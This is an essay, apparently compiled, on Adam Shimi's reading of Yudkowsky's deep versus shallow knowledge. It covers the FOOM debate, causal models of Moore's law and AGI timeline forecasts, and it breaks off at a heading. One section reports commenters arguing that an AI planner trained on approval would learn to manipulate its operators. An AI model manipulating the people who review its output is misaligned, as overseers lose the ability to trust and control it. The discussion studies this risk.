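# Adam Shimi's reading of Eliezer Yudkowsky on deep and shallow knowledge

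## Adam Shimi's study of how alignment researchers reason

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, especially systems that may one day be smarter than their builders. Eliezer Yudkowsky has worked on the problem since the early 2000s and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He holds that alignment is extremely hard and that one mistake with a powerful enough system could kill everyone. On 5 December 2021, Adam Shimi, then an independent alignment researcher, published "Interpreting Yudkowsky on Deep vs Shallow Knowledge" on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers post their work. Shimi wanted to know what kind of reasoning lay behind Yudkowsky's confidence. He concluded that Yudkowsky relies on causal knowledge that compresses many cases into a few principles, and that such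 knowledge is mainly useful for working out what cannot succeed.

Much of the material came from two debates. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued with the economist Robin Hanson over "FOOM", the idea that an AI could grow more capable very fast by repeatedly improving itself. The second debate, the Late 2021 MIRI Conversations, took place in writing on Discord channels that MIRI opened for it. Yudkowsky mainly debated Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, and Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. Ajeya Cotra, Carl Shulman, Rohin Shah and others joined in, and MIRI published the transcripts with very little editing.

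### A view that Yudkowsky could not convey

Ngo and Yudkowsky began their discussion on 5 September 2021, with Nate Soares of MIRI moderating. Ngo was more hopeful, partly because he expected AI systems to eventually do most of the alignment work. He thought people might build systems that understand the world far better than humans do but have little drive to act on that understanding, such as a superhuman theorem prover with no goals outside mathematics. Yudkowsky replied that people propose an AI "which does X but not Y" when they don't realise what X and Y have in common, and that seeing this takes a deep theoretical grasp that is hard to pass on. He said that, similarly, nobody can build a system that drives red cars very well but lacks the basic ability to drive blue ones.

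Ngo then asked what doing science and taking over the world have in common. Yudkowsky said he had not had much luck explaining that to anyone, and argued instead that people who don't know what two abilities share will overestimate how easily they can be separated. Ngo replied that there is also a bias in the other direction, since people who don't know the mechanisms behind different abilities tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, adding that someone ignorant of eyes and ears would be too quick to assume that any sentient being both sees and hears. This concession matters because, if ignorance can distort the estimate in either direction, the appeal to bias cannot settle the question. The case then rests on the knowledge that Yudkowsky had been unable to convey.

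Later that day Yudkowsky explained why he was not just laying out his intuitions about cognition. He wrote that people might need "homework exercises" to grasp how one structure appears in many places, and that he had not figured out the exercises. He came back to this on 8 September, saying that some children see that 1 + 2 equals 2 + 1 and generalise at once to all numbers, while others need to watch someone reorder apples on a table, and then banknotes. He also recalled the physicist Richard Feynman's story of students who had learned that "a medium with an index" polarises the light it reflects, but never connected the phrase with sunlight coming off water. He complained that when he argued someone out of one perpetual motion machine, that person invented a more complicated one.

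Yudkowsky sketched a possible exercise in which a student would repeatedly try to design an agent that lets people press its shutdown button but doesn't force them to, and a teacher would show how each design fails. But the student would have to work within expected utility theory, in which a coherent agent chooses by weighing the value and probability of outcomes. Yudkowsky expected the student to conclude that the answer was to build an agent without explicit utilities.

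Yudkowsky thus left outsiders with a very strong conclusion about human survival and an admission that he could not put his reasons for it into words. Shimi got around this by going back through the essays on reasoning that Yudkowsky had spent years writing. He found that Yudkowsky had explained what he meant by "deep" reasoning thirteen years earlier, while arguing with Hanson.

### Epistemic strategies and the Cookbook

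Shimi was already working on a larger study of what he calls epistemic strategies, which are ways of producing knowledge, such as running experiments, proving theorems or reasoning from constraints. Its first essay, "On Solving Problems Before They Appear", starts with a thought experiment in which someone has to cure a disease that does not exist yet, so there are no patients to examine and no way to test a drug. Shimi argued that alignment researchers were in much the same position, because nobody had yet built the technology or encountered the problem they were working on.

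Scientists normally propose a model, derive predictions from it and check them against the world. Engineers try the best design they have, see how it fails and try again. Neither approach carries over to alignment without extra work. Researchers can experiment on today's language models, but they then need a separate argument that the results tell them something about far more capable systems, and no available experiment can check that argument directly. Trial and error is also risky because a failure with a dangerous enough system may leave nobody alive to try again. Shimi concluded that the methods of science and engineering lose their usual guarantees in alignment, though not that they are useless. In his view, alignment researchers therefore borrow methods from wherever they can and often don't say which one they are using. Newcomers and critics are then liable to judge an argument by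 the wrong standard.

Shimi draws his examples from theoretical computer science, a field he admires for extracting knowledge from unlikely places. One example concerns the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind's level of competence does not determine its goals. People new to the subject often suggest that a sufficiently intelligent machine would realise what its makers really wanted and do that. Shimi compares the thesis to a set of results about P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Complexity theorists have proved that three families of technique cannot settle the question by themselves, so they can quickly assess a new proof by asking how it gets past those barriers. The orthogonality thesis provides the same kind of check on any argument that derives good behaviour from competence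 alone. Bostrom allows that it has exceptions, since some goals may require a minimum of competence. On Shimi's account this hardly matters, because the thesis can be useful as a check without being literally true of every possible mind. His reading of Yudkowsky follows much the same pattern, in which a principle excludes a whole class of proposals and a reader can judge a new proposal by whether it addresses the principle at all.

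Another example shows how naming the strategy can change what counts as a good objection. Goodhart's law holds that a measure which tracks what people want tends to stop tracking it once someone optimises the measure hard. Critics object that human values keep changing, so there is no fixed target for the measure to drift away from. Shimi answers with a reduction, a computer science technique for showing that one problem is at least as hard as another. If hitting a fixed target is hard, hitting a moving one should be at least as hard. The dispute is then about whether the moving target is the harder case, and he grants that people disagree about that.

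In a comment collected under *All of Adam Shai's Comments + Replies*, the experimental neuroscientist Adam Shai asked Shimi how far some of these strategies differ from everyday research, since neuroscientists are often unsure what the right next question is either. His point is fair, and Shimi had already conceded part of it by saying that most fields use odd strategies somewhere. A narrower difference remains, because neuroscientists can experiment on a brain even when their question is poor.

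Shimi's *Epistemic Cookbook for Alignment* brings together five essays on the strategies behind particular pieces of alignment research:

- *On Solving Problems Before They Appear* contains the general argument just described.
- *Epistemic Strategies of Selection Theorems* is about mathematical results on what kinds of agent a selection process, such as evolution or training, tends to produce.
- *Epistemic Strategies of Safety-Capabilities Tradeoffs* is about reasoning on how far safety and ability pull against each other in an AI system.
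- *Interpreting Yudkowsky on Deep vs Shallow Knowledge* is about one man's way of arguing.
- *Redwood's Technique-Focused Epistemic Strategy* is about Redwood Research, an alignment laboratory, and research that centres on techniques.

Unlike the others, the essay on Yudkowsky analyzes a way of reasoning rather than a theorem or experiment. That reasoning is spread over many years of blog posts, papers and chat logs, so Shimi had to reconstruct the strategy before he could describe it.

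### What the essay attempts and what it leaves out

Shimi chose not to criticise Yudkowsky's ideas in the essay, and looked for the best explanation that fits Yudkowsky's words. He estimates that about 70% of the essay is quotation. He calls the result a "lower-bound" on the power of Yudkowsky's argument, which he tried to make as high as he could. Yudkowsky's argument should therefore be at least as strong as Shimi's version, and any flaws in that version may be Shimi's own.

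That works only if Shimi's mistakes all make the argument weaker. A sympathetic reader who searches thirteen years of essays for the best sense of a phrase can also produce a tidier and stronger idea than the author had in mind. The one real safeguard was that Yudkowsky, Ngo and several other researchers read a draft and commented on it. Their comments are not an endorsement, though, and Shimi told his readers to side with Yudkowsky if Yudkowsky said the reading had missed the point.

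At least one of those comments changed the essay. Yudkowsky pointed out that he had been using "deep patterns" in two senses. Shimi calls the first *deep knowledge*, a kind of human theory together with the strategies for reaching it, and the second *deep cognition*, the general problem-solving patterns that Yudkowsky expects to find inside a powerful AI. The two are easy to confuse because Yudkowsky claims to have deep knowledge about deep cognition. He was describing cognition inside a machine when he told Ngo that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, worked by an interaction of masses of memorised shallow patterns, but he was describing his own knowledge when he spoke of a theoretical grasp that he could not convey.

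Shimi writes almost entirely about deep knowledge. He said he saw a link between it and deep problem-solving patterns, but did not understand the link well enough to write something that would convince both himself and Yudkowsky. This is a large omission, because Ngo had asked on 5 September what the deep problem-solving patterns behind mathematics and alignment research are, and Shimi does not answer that question in his essay. Someone could accept his whole account of how Yudkowsky reasons without learning whether proving theorems and conquering the world rely on the same patterns.

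In a note of 6 November 2021 at the head of the first transcript, Yudkowsky also asked people not to report the dialogue by announcing his "MAIN idea" or "KEY POINT". He wanted them to write "Eliezer replied that" instead of "Eliezer's main reply is". He explained that each person has different sticking points and the conversation changes to suit them, so naming his main idea means guessing at his state of mind, often wrongly, whereas his replies can be observed.

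Shimi's essay only partly fits this request. He does not rank Yudkowsky's arguments, and he marks his conjectures with phrases like "my best guess" and "seems". But he infers a single way of thinking from scattered remarks, which is close to what Yudkowsky was warning about. The long quotations offer some protection, since readers can compare the inference with Yudkowsky's words. Still, it would be a mistake to cite the essay as a statement of Yudkowsky's main beliefs about AI.

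### Conjecture and Refine

In early 2022 Shimi spent two months studying on his own initiative. He had grown frustrated with rushing from one confusion in the field to the next and never having time to build better tools. He recorded the study in *Becoming Stronger as Epistemologist*, a series with essays on analogy in the history of thermodynamics, on the philosopher Michel Foucault and on what scientists do beyond passively testing hypotheses. In April 2022 Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour publicly launched Conjecture, a London company that aimed to scale up alignment research, and Shimi was among its early staff. His essay on Yudkowsky had appeared four months earlier, so it belongs to his independent work.

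At Conjecture he extended the argument about problems that do not exist yet. Shimi (2022), in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, listed six assumptions that scientists and engineers tend to make without noticing. Two of them restate the earlier essay: that researchers have direct access to the thing they study, and that they can safely try again after a failure. (The Apollo programme relied heavily on the second. Its parts broke all the time, and the engineers tested and fixed them until they stopped breaking.) The other four concern strong optimisation, a system's power to push the world towards particular outcomes:

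- Engineers assume limits on the forces their design must withstand, and nobody knows a useful limit for future AI.
- They estimate future behaviour from the range of behaviour possible now, while a strong optimiser makes improbable states of the world probable.
- They study a system apart from its surroundings, although attackers can break into a computer by way of details such as its power consumption.
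- They expect a push to have a predictable effect, yet a cancer that drugs have blocked along one signalling pathway may adapt and use another.

The failure of one assumption can also cause another to fail. If nothing limits how bad a first failure could be, researchers cannot count on a second try, so they have to understand the system before they have access to it. Shimi asked colleagues to debate the assumptions without requiring them to give any up, though he added that Conjecture expected all six to break by default.

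He also tried to put his view of how knowledge grows into practice with Refine, a three-month fellowship. It was for people who wanted to start their own lines of conceptual alignment research, meaning work on the nature of the problem and possible approaches to it. He advertised it for London, with travel, housing and a stipend of about $3,000 a month. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for the first cohort of five, which ran from August to October 2022. Shimi planned to start them in France for administrative reasons.

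He gave the reasoning in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). No existing approach looked to him like a full solution. He argued that, in the history of science, answers to hard questions tend to come from bits of evidence revealed by many different framings, which someone may then unify and compress. Training programmes in alignment worked against this variety, he thought, because newcomers learned from established researchers and absorbed their "ontological commitments", or assumptions about what the problem is made of. Refine would instead use generalist mentors who could see both value and problems in almost any approach, though at first Shimi would be the only one. Fellows would spend two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and how alignment research produces knowledge, then ten weeks proposing ideas, getting feedback and writing them up.

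Shimi discusses compression in both the essay on Yudkowsky and the plan for Refine, but he places it at different stages. In the 2021 essay, a thinker already holds a compressed principle and uses it to decide which hypotheses deserve attention. The leading example is Einstein in his armchair. In the model behind Refine, compression comes last, if at all, after many people have made what Shimi calls productive mistakes. He says explicitly that the answers do not come from a lone genius who sees through the irrelevant details. Both accounts can be true, since someone eventually has to do the compressing, but they lead to different advice. Researchers who trusted the first would look for the person with the deepest principle and try to learn it, while Refine was meant to keep newcomers from adopting any one person's view of the problem too early.

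In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), Shimi scored the programme's first cohort zero out of five on the original aim of producing researchers with radically different agendas. Two fellows were pursuing their own ideas, though not radically new ones, and a third was still developing their own. A fourth had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, and the fifth felt they needed more training. All five said they would highly recommend the programme, and together they had posted about 25 pieces on the Alignment Forum.

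Shimi blamed weak recruitment, selection and teaching. He had advertised on effective altruist and rationalist websites and chat groups, which produced applicants who were too similar and would not have brought in a linguist or a sociologist. Each fellow was also weak in at least one trait that independent research requires, such as tolerance for its hardships or the ability to generate ideas. The teaching was mostly discussion and feedback, and he thought it should have included more explicit exercises and an early effort to find flaws in models of alignment. Yudkowsky had encountered the same lack of exercises a year earlier, from a different position.

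He planned no further cohorts. Meeting the goal properly would have taken more effort, and SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers, was already bringing people into conceptual work successfully. He also thought his own team's research at Conjecture was more fundamental and more neglected. By then he doubted the goal itself, since training others to find new directions leaves the hard question of what would solve alignment to the next generation. Refine hardly tested whether variety helps, because it was a pilot with five people and one mentor, and the recruits were so alike.

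### Later work on method

Shimi returned to a three-person team with Lucas Teixeira and Daniel Clothiaux. Conjecture's *Methodological Therapy* sets out their plan to help established researchers by uncovering and then questioning ideas about method that those researchers had long taken for granted.

Some of Shimi's later writing, which extends well beyond AI, bears directly on the 2021 essay. In *My Model of Epistemology* (2024), he starts from the facts that the world is complex and humans are not that smart. People can still cook meals and build bridges because they exploit what he calls epistemic regularities, features of a situation that let them skip most of the computation. A cook, for example, can ignore the microscopic structure of an onion. Physics has an unusual number of these regularities. The quantities physicists study tend to follow simple functions, experiments do not permanently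 alter the laws under study, and publishing a theory about atoms does not change how they behave. Shimi therefore expects methods from physics to fail in other fields unless someone gives an argument that the regularities they depend on are present there.

Shimi does not use this argument against Yudkowsky there, but it applies to him. Yudkowsky's favourite illustrations of deep knowledge, thermodynamics and Einstein's route to relativity, both come from physics. Shimi's later view implies that someone who reasons about AI in the same style should explain which regularities make minds, or optimising processes, as tractable as heat and gravity. Shimi did not ask for such an explanation when he reported the physics examples in 2021.

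By October 2024 Shimi was publishing under the name *For Methods*, a reply to the philosopher Paul Feyerabend's book *Against Method*. Like Feyerabend, he dislikes the idea that there is one true method, and he counts Bayes and the textbook scientific method among the false ideals. Here too he differs somewhat from Yudkowsky, whose essays on reasoning are Bayesian throughout. But unlike Feyerabend, Shimi thinks the variety of methods has a structure someone could describe.

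He defends that programme in an essay on the renamed blog. *A Methodologist's Apology* lists alignment among the fields where powerful methods have failed, and asserts that it has made next to no progress in ten years, without offering a measure of progress. His example of what success would look like comes from a talk by the programmer Jimmy Koppel. In the eighteenth century the Royal Navy learned to prevent scurvy with lemon juice, then lost the cure in the nineteenth after switching to limes, because nobody knew that vitamin C was the active ingredient. The rule "eat citrus" needs a long list of caveats, about limes, boiling and copper vessels, all of which "get vitamin C" explains. Shimi would like to replace methods of the first sort with methods of the second. In effect, he wants causal explanations that compress many cases, much like what he had found in Yudkowsky. He admits that he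 is still far from a full theory of the regularities this would require.

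## Causes, trends and what deep knowledge rules out

During the 2008 debate, Hanson kept asking Yudkowsky why he called some reasoning "deep" and other reasoning "surface". Yudkowsky answered on 18 November in "The Weak Inside View", a post that Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) later reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. He wrote that he grew suspicious when an argument assumed a pattern would continue even though the causes one level below it had changed. His example was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Human engineers produce that trend, and their brains have run at the same speed throughout. Anyone who extends the curve past the arrival of superintelligent machines assumes it will stay the same after machines take over the engineers' work.

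Yudkowsky didn't object to shorter forecasts, and said he wouldn't bet against someone who just extended the graph to 2015. So the same curve can be good evidence for one forecast and poor evidence for another, depending on what changes before the forecast date.

Shimi concludes from this that a trend stops being reliable when its causal generator, the process that produces it, changes, and that people who don't know the generator will have trouble noticing the change. He asks the reader to imagine a restaurant where a favourite dish has been excellent on each of the last 20 visits. A new cook, a new supplier or even a different time of day might spoil it, and a diner who doesn't know why the dish is good can't tell which of these matters. A diner who knows that the seasoning makes it good can work out what to expect if the restaurant changes its supplier, but is then no longer relying on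 the record of 20 good meals.

### When past cases are a good guide

"The Weak Inside View" leaves plenty of room for predicting from trends. When every part of a problem is precisely predictable, as with a moon rocket's trajectory, people can calculate an outcome that nobody has seen before. Yudkowsky called this the Strong Inside View. When a problem resembles many earlier ones with similar causes, and planners tend to be too optimistic, he preferred the outside view, which means predicting from how the earlier cases turned out and ignoring the reasons why this one seems special. But when the underlying causes change, he expected people using the outside view to end up arguing about which past cases count as similar. He thought the best anyone could do then was the Weak Inside View, which means picturing the causal process and drawing loose, qualitative conclusions where the support falls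 heavily on one side.

Yudkowsky admitted that he had built this scheme partly after the fact, to explain why he avoided numerical forecasts. Hanson had suggested checking Yudkowsky's theory against past growth rates, but it had never occurred to Yudkowsky that his view of intelligence should produce numbers.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) says the outside view can conflict with a lesson from economics. People estimating when they will finish their Christmas shopping are usually far too optimistic, and picturing the details makes their estimates worse. They do better by recalling when they finished last year. That is a reason to stick to things one can measure and to distrust clever stories. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas gave a reason to do the opposite. Economists had observed the Phillips curve, a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, while the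 US Federal Reserve was trying to hold inflation down. When the Fed accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect continuing inflation, and the curve shifted. The measurements had been accurate, but the trade-off depended on the policy that the Fed had changed.

In 2008 Yudkowsky struggled to think of a historical case in which a surface trend conflicted with a causal argument. The Phillips curve comes close to being one, and the causal argument turned out to be right. But high inflation and high unemployment were already appearing together when Lucas wrote, so his paper is better evidence that causal models can explain why a trend broke than that they can predict the break.

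### Five doublings of Moore's law

A made-up example shows what a causal model can and can't determine. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years. If the trend continues, the next five doublings will take ten years. Now suppose that the whole delay is time engineers spend thinking, and that from today the engineers are programs running on the newest chips. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next one takes a year, and the one after that six months. If instead one year of each delay is factory work, which takes just as long however fast the engineers think, only the rest of the delay shrinks.

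| Doubling | Trend continues (years) | All thinking time (years) | Half factory work (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.125 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.125 | 1.0625 |
| Total | 10 | about 3.9 | about 6.9 |

Progress accelerates in both causal models, but by very different amounts. If the delay is all thinking time, no number of doublings takes more than four years in total. If half of it is factory work, each doubling still takes at least a year, so progress never becomes more than twice as fast as it was. Yudkowsky was therefore willing to say that things should speed up, but not that the doubling time should halve. FOOM, however, depends on how much progress speeds up, and the arguments can strongly favor acceleration without strongly favoring explosive acceleration.

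Yudkowsky worked through the all-thinking case in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another post from the debate. He let *y* stand for the total thinking time that researchers have put in, and assumed that computer speed grows as *e^y*. Once the researchers run on the computers, that speed is also the rate at which they accumulate thinking time, so *dy/dt = e^y*. The solution is *y = −ln(C − t)*, which becomes infinite at a finite date *C*. If one doubling of speed takes 18 months, the next takes nine. Yudkowsky said that physics would stop the process well short of infinity, and that the scenario was not remotely realistic. He added that if sensors and manipulators were the bottleneck, the equation should track progress in those instead, which is much the same worry as the one about factory work above.

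He also pointed out that we cannot tell from past data which version of Moore's law is right. As long as engineers think at a constant speed, "chips double every so many orbits of Mars" and "chips double after so much thinking" fit the data equally well. The only reason to prefer the version about thinking comes from a view about what causes the trend.

Hanson replied that the model was extremely stark and left out what even the simplest models of economic growth usually include. He said factors can encourage one another in a loop without growth accelerating. A commenter on "The Weak Inside View" gave a possible reason: chip designers already rely on computers, and each generation poses harder problems, so it may take ever more machine intelligence just to keep up the pace. In the example above, if each doubling took twice as much thinking as the last, engineers running on the new chips would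 need two years for each doubling, while human engineers would need 62 years for all five. Faster minds would still do better than slower ones, as Yudkowsky argued, but the curve on the graph wouldn't bend.

### Excluding what cannot work

Shimi concluded from Yudkowsky's treatment of Moore's law that causal models with different details may still rule out the same outcome, which makes negative claims easier to support than precise positive ones. On his reading, deep knowledge supplies constraints, which exclude part of the hypothesis space (the set of all answers one might consider) without picking out a single answer. This is true even when the theory behind them is exact. Expected utility theory, for instance, is fully mathematical but doesn't predict what any particular AI will do next.

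Yudkowsky's usual comparison is with thermodynamics. A physicist can reject a perpetual motion machine without studying its gears, because the laws of thermodynamics rule out every such machine. The comparison shows the form of his reasoning about AI, but he did not claim the same certainty there. In his second discussion with Ngo, he said that he is very confident when he has a detailed formal theory that has made correct advance predictions, and that otherwise he says how things look and stays on the lookout for a miracle. He added that they wouldn't even be having the debate if this were a matter of thermodynamics.

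Yudkowsky's 2008 essay "Qualitative Strategies of Friendliness" applies this reasoning to plans for making AI safe. Many of the plans he saw might appear to work while the AI was less capable than people and then fail once it was more capable, because a weak system can't create the unusual conditions in which the plan breaks down. One proposal he criticised in the Hanson debate would train an AI on pictures of smiling people so that it came to value happiness. He expected a powerful enough version to fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. He was scornful of developers who promised to test for such problems and fix them as they came up, since all the tests would take place before the AI became more capable than people. In his terms, a run of good results from weak systems is another trend that people extend past a change in its causes.

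The constraint doesn't depend on spotting the particular way a plan will fail. Yudkowsky made a similar point in "Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia" (2017), where he said a system's safety rests on a story about why it is safe. Someone with ordinary paranoia thinks of attacks and blocks them one at a time. The deeper skill is to make the story depend on as few assumptions as possible. He allowed fallbacks in case the main defence failed, as long as they didn't make the system harder to understand.

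One reader of Shimi's essay suggested that the security mindset alone was enough to show the danger of FOOM, since humanity has so many weaknesses that a fast, clever attacker could exploit. Shimi disagreed, arguing that people can use security thinking to prepare for a powerful AI once they have reason to expect one, but not as the reason to expect it, just as they can't use it to conclude that hackers can read passwords out of people's minds.

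#### Arguing from what is left

Constraints can also support a positive conclusion. Shimi notes that if they rule out every known hypothesis but one, that is strong evidence for the one that remains. Yudkowsky argued for FOOM this way in 2013. He thought history had already falsified most regular growth curves that would not lead to FOOM, and proposed that each side of the dispute formally state which curves it thought history ruled out. He expected this to produce a few yes-or-no answers but no exact growth rates.

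How much probability the remaining hypothesis gains depends on how complete the list was. Suppose someone gives five hypotheses 10% each and reserves 50% for possibilities nobody has thought of. Ruling out four of the five raises the last one to only about 17%, whereas it would have reached 100% without the reserve.

In 2008, Hanson had attacked a similar argument of Yudkowsky's, that a self-improving AI would either stall or take off because only a narrow range of conditions would make it grow at a pace people are used to. Hanson imagined a start-up that surveys many models of demand, finds that nearly all predict either very slow or very fast growth, and advertises itself as a superb investment because even a 0.1% chance of very fast growth would pay off. He said investors should ignore this because very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions, whatever share of the abstract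 models predicts such returns. Yudkowsky answered that most AIs would not take off, but that Microsoft and Google exist, so no universal law forbids very fast growth. This answer defends FOOM as a possibility but does not show that the growth curves he had set aside were wrong.

#### Answering a constraint

Shimi used the perpetual motion comparison to explain why so many proposals failed to persuade Yudkowsky. The laws of thermodynamics play the same role as the barriers around P versus NP, and an inventor deserves attention only for offering a plausible way past them. Similarly, an alignment proposal has almost no chance of persuading Yudkowsky if it doesn't engage with the constraint he has in mind.

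This is good advice for anyone who wants to change Yudkowsky's mind, but it doesn't make him right. An inventor can look up the laws of thermodynamics, but Yudkowsky had been unable to put his constraint into words, so his opponents could hardly answer it.

### A planner and a loaded gun

One commenter thought that one of Yudkowsky's own arguments was shallow. People sometimes propose an AI that only writes plans and leaves humans to decide whether to carry them out. Yudkowsky had objected that such a planner is "only one line of outer shell command away" from being something big and scary, and so is liable to be dangerous in many ways. The commenter replied that one could equally say that a loaded gun is one trigger pull away from killing someone and is therefore deadly in many ways, whereas a causal model of a gun explains which operations are deadly and why. The commenter did not reject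 Yudkowsky's conclusion, but was more persuaded by arguments that describe a mechanism, such as how training can produce a model with a goal of its own.

Another commenter replied that a shallow presentation can rest on a deeper idea, in this case that any system that matches people at most mental tasks will almost certainly match them at all such tasks, including deception. If people carry out the planner's plans, it acts through them. The first commenter wasn't convinced, and imagined reading a plan that began with manipulating the operator, then simply not running it. The reply was that a competent planner would foresee this and not propose a plan that fails when someone reads it. But the first commenter pointed out that searching for plans that would work if carried out is different from searching for plans that would work on the person reading them.

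A third participant asked how anyone would train the planner. If the trainers reward plans that sound effective, however unpleasant, they will get plans they don't want to use. If they reward only plans that look nice enough to approve, training favours plans that manipulate whoever reads them. The original critic said they found this kind of deep argument more persuasive, because it identified a process that could produce the dangerous plans.

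The reply was right that a one-line remark may have a real model behind it. But listeners can only assess the argument they are given, and here someone else supplied the causal step. By Shimi's own account of shallow knowledge, the critic had good reason to ask for more than the remark about the shell command.

### The forecast that is always thirty years away

In December 2021 Yudkowsky also published "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can do. He mainly criticised a long report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra used comparisons with the brain and evolution to estimate how much computing power it would take to train such an AI, and then estimated when that much would become affordable. According to *Biological Anchors*, a summary on the blog Astral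 Codex Ten, the report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

In his critique, which he wrote as a dialogue, Yudkowsky mentions "Platt's law", a joking rule that forecasts always put strong AI about 30 years away. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecasting researcher, thought this was an important part of the case. He understood Yudkowsky to be saying that Cotra's model had enough adjustable parameters to produce almost any date, and that unconscious bias had skewed the result towards the usual one.

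Shimi disagreed strongly. Platt's law, he argued, was superfluous, and none of Yudkowsky's arguments would change without it:

- The name "Platt" appears six times in about 20,000 words.
- When the character Eliezer makes a crack about adjustable parameters and the figure of 30 years, the character who speaks for Open Philanthropy rebukes him, and Yudkowsky wrote both parts.
- The figure gets most of its discussion from another character, whom Shimi considered a straw man.
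- Relying on a superficial regularity would contradict everything that Shimi had just extracted from Yudkowsky's writing.

The last point is weaker than the others. If Yudkowsky had relied on a bare regularity, that would count against Shimi's reading, so Shimi can't use the reading to show that Yudkowsky didn't rely on one. Kokotajlo's version also isn't shallow in Shimi's sense, because it identifies forecasters' bias, acting through loose parameters, as the cause of the pattern.

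Shimi thought the real argument was that evolution and human researchers search in different ways. Evolution stumbled on human intelligence, while researchers can have insights, so anyone who uses the first process to predict the second must show that the two are closely enough connected. Besides, predicting a date from an amount of computing power requires knowing how to turn computing power into AGI, and people who knew that would nearly have built it. Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, replied that the report used evolution mainly as an upper bound. Even if two processes are very different, it can be reasonable to guess that the second will need no more computing power than the first. His answer is good as far as it goes, since a bound needs a much weaker connection than an estimate does.

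In 2026, Astral Codex Ten concluded in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that AGI in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible. Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of computing had been fairly close, but she had greatly underestimated how quickly better algorithms would make training more efficient. She put the improvement at about 30% a year, while the later estimate was 200%. She had said at the time that she had researched this part least. The blog interpreted Yudkowsky as predicting a new paradigm, which had not arrived, and progress had stayed fairly smooth and measurable. But he had also argued that AGI would come sooner than Cotra's report said, either because existing methods would succeed quickly or because researchers would find others, and the blog judged that reasoning basically right.

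### Who chooses the level

Every trend has causes, and those causes have causes, so explaining a trend means choosing how far down to go. Hanson thought that the words "deep" and "surface" hid this choice. In his post "Abstraction, Not Analogy", he wrote that a hammer's mass and volume matter to someone who has to carry it, while its colour and texture matter to someone who wants to hang it on a wall. Comparing a hammer with a mask because they have similar colours is a surface analogy for the first purpose and a deep analysis for the second. He concluded that an abstraction should be judged by whether it suits the question, and he thought that the economics of growth and innovation suited this one.

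Yudkowsky replied by asking where the abstractions come from. Someone might expect hemlock to kill Socrates because it has killed other people, or because they know how the poison acts on nerves and muscles. Knowing the biochemistry would still help with a creature that nobody had ever poisoned. He thought that putting brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI in one category because growth sped up each time came close to assuming Hanson's conclusion. Yet he had already said in "The Weak Inside View" that whether something is surface or deep depends on the change one wants to extrapolate past, which is close to Hanson's view that it depends on the purpose.

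Hanson and Yudkowsky differed more over what justifies using a new abstraction. Hanson wanted people to use abstractions that many researchers had tested on familiar cases. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which later scored the debate's side predictions, judged this a pretty good policy. Yudkowsky answered that familiar cases often fit several abstractions. The record of Moore's law is equally compatible with a law about calendar time, one about growing investment with diminishing returns, and one about the efforts of human researchers. Testing these laws on that record doesn't show which will still hold when the researchers change.

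But Yudkowsky's own position is easy to abuse, since anyone can say that their case is too new for comparison. He had raised this problem himself in *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue in which Plato asks what will stop software managers from claiming that their project is as different from other projects as a cat is from a human. The other speaker replies that such managers are fools and nothing can be done about it. This reply doesn't help people work out whether they are making the same mistake.

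Hanson's rule was hard to apply too. When Yudkowsky asked which tested model covered researchers who run on computers, Hanson cited his own paper, which adapted a simple growth model to machine workers. Yudkowsky objected that it left out minds faster than human ones, and asked how many new assumptions someone could add to an old model before it counted as untested. Hanson replied that standard models combine the number of workers, their hours and their speed into a single quantity of labour. Yudkowsky said that adding a hundred times as many people doesn't achieve as much as giving the original group a hundred times as many years. Hanson then allowed that a model could reasonably treat the speed of researchers differently from that of other workers, but he never said how many new assumptions would make a model untested.

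## Compression and the example of Einstein

Anyone who prefers a causal model to a well-tested trend needs a reason to trust the model. Shimi thought the need for such a reason was the biggest difficulty that Hanson, Ngo and Christiano had with Yudkowsky's position. His best guess at Yudkowsky's answer was that deep knowledge compresses what successful hypotheses have in common, so that people can rederive those hypotheses from it without ad hoc fixes, and that it also rules out a good deal. Shimi's main example was Albert Einstein, who completed general relativity, his theory of gravity, in November 1915.

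### The theory and what led to it

In 1919 the astronomer Arthur Eddington led expeditions to check, during a solar eclipse, whether the Sun's gravity bends starlight as much as Einstein had predicted. A journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the observations contradicted his theory. He said he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky defended this reply in *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007). So many equations are possible, he argued, that Einstein must already have had a lot of evidence when the right ones first occurred to him. It would be an odd coincidence if Einstein had just enough evidence to think of them but too little to be confident in them.

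Shimi first took this to mean that general relativity was itself the deep knowledge. *Einstein's Speed* (2008) changed his mind. In it, Yudkowsky described Einstein working out what the known laws of physics had in common and inferring from that what a law of gravity should be like. Einstein thought, for instance, that someone in a closed room shouldn't be able to tell whether the room was accelerating one way or the rest of the universe was accelerating the other way. The new theory also had to conserve energy and momentum. Shimi now took the deep knowledge to be these constraints on what a physical law can look like, which Einstein used to find general relativity. Shimi thought he had picked the theory at first partly because it was the part that experiments had confirmed.

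### Guessing with 10% probability

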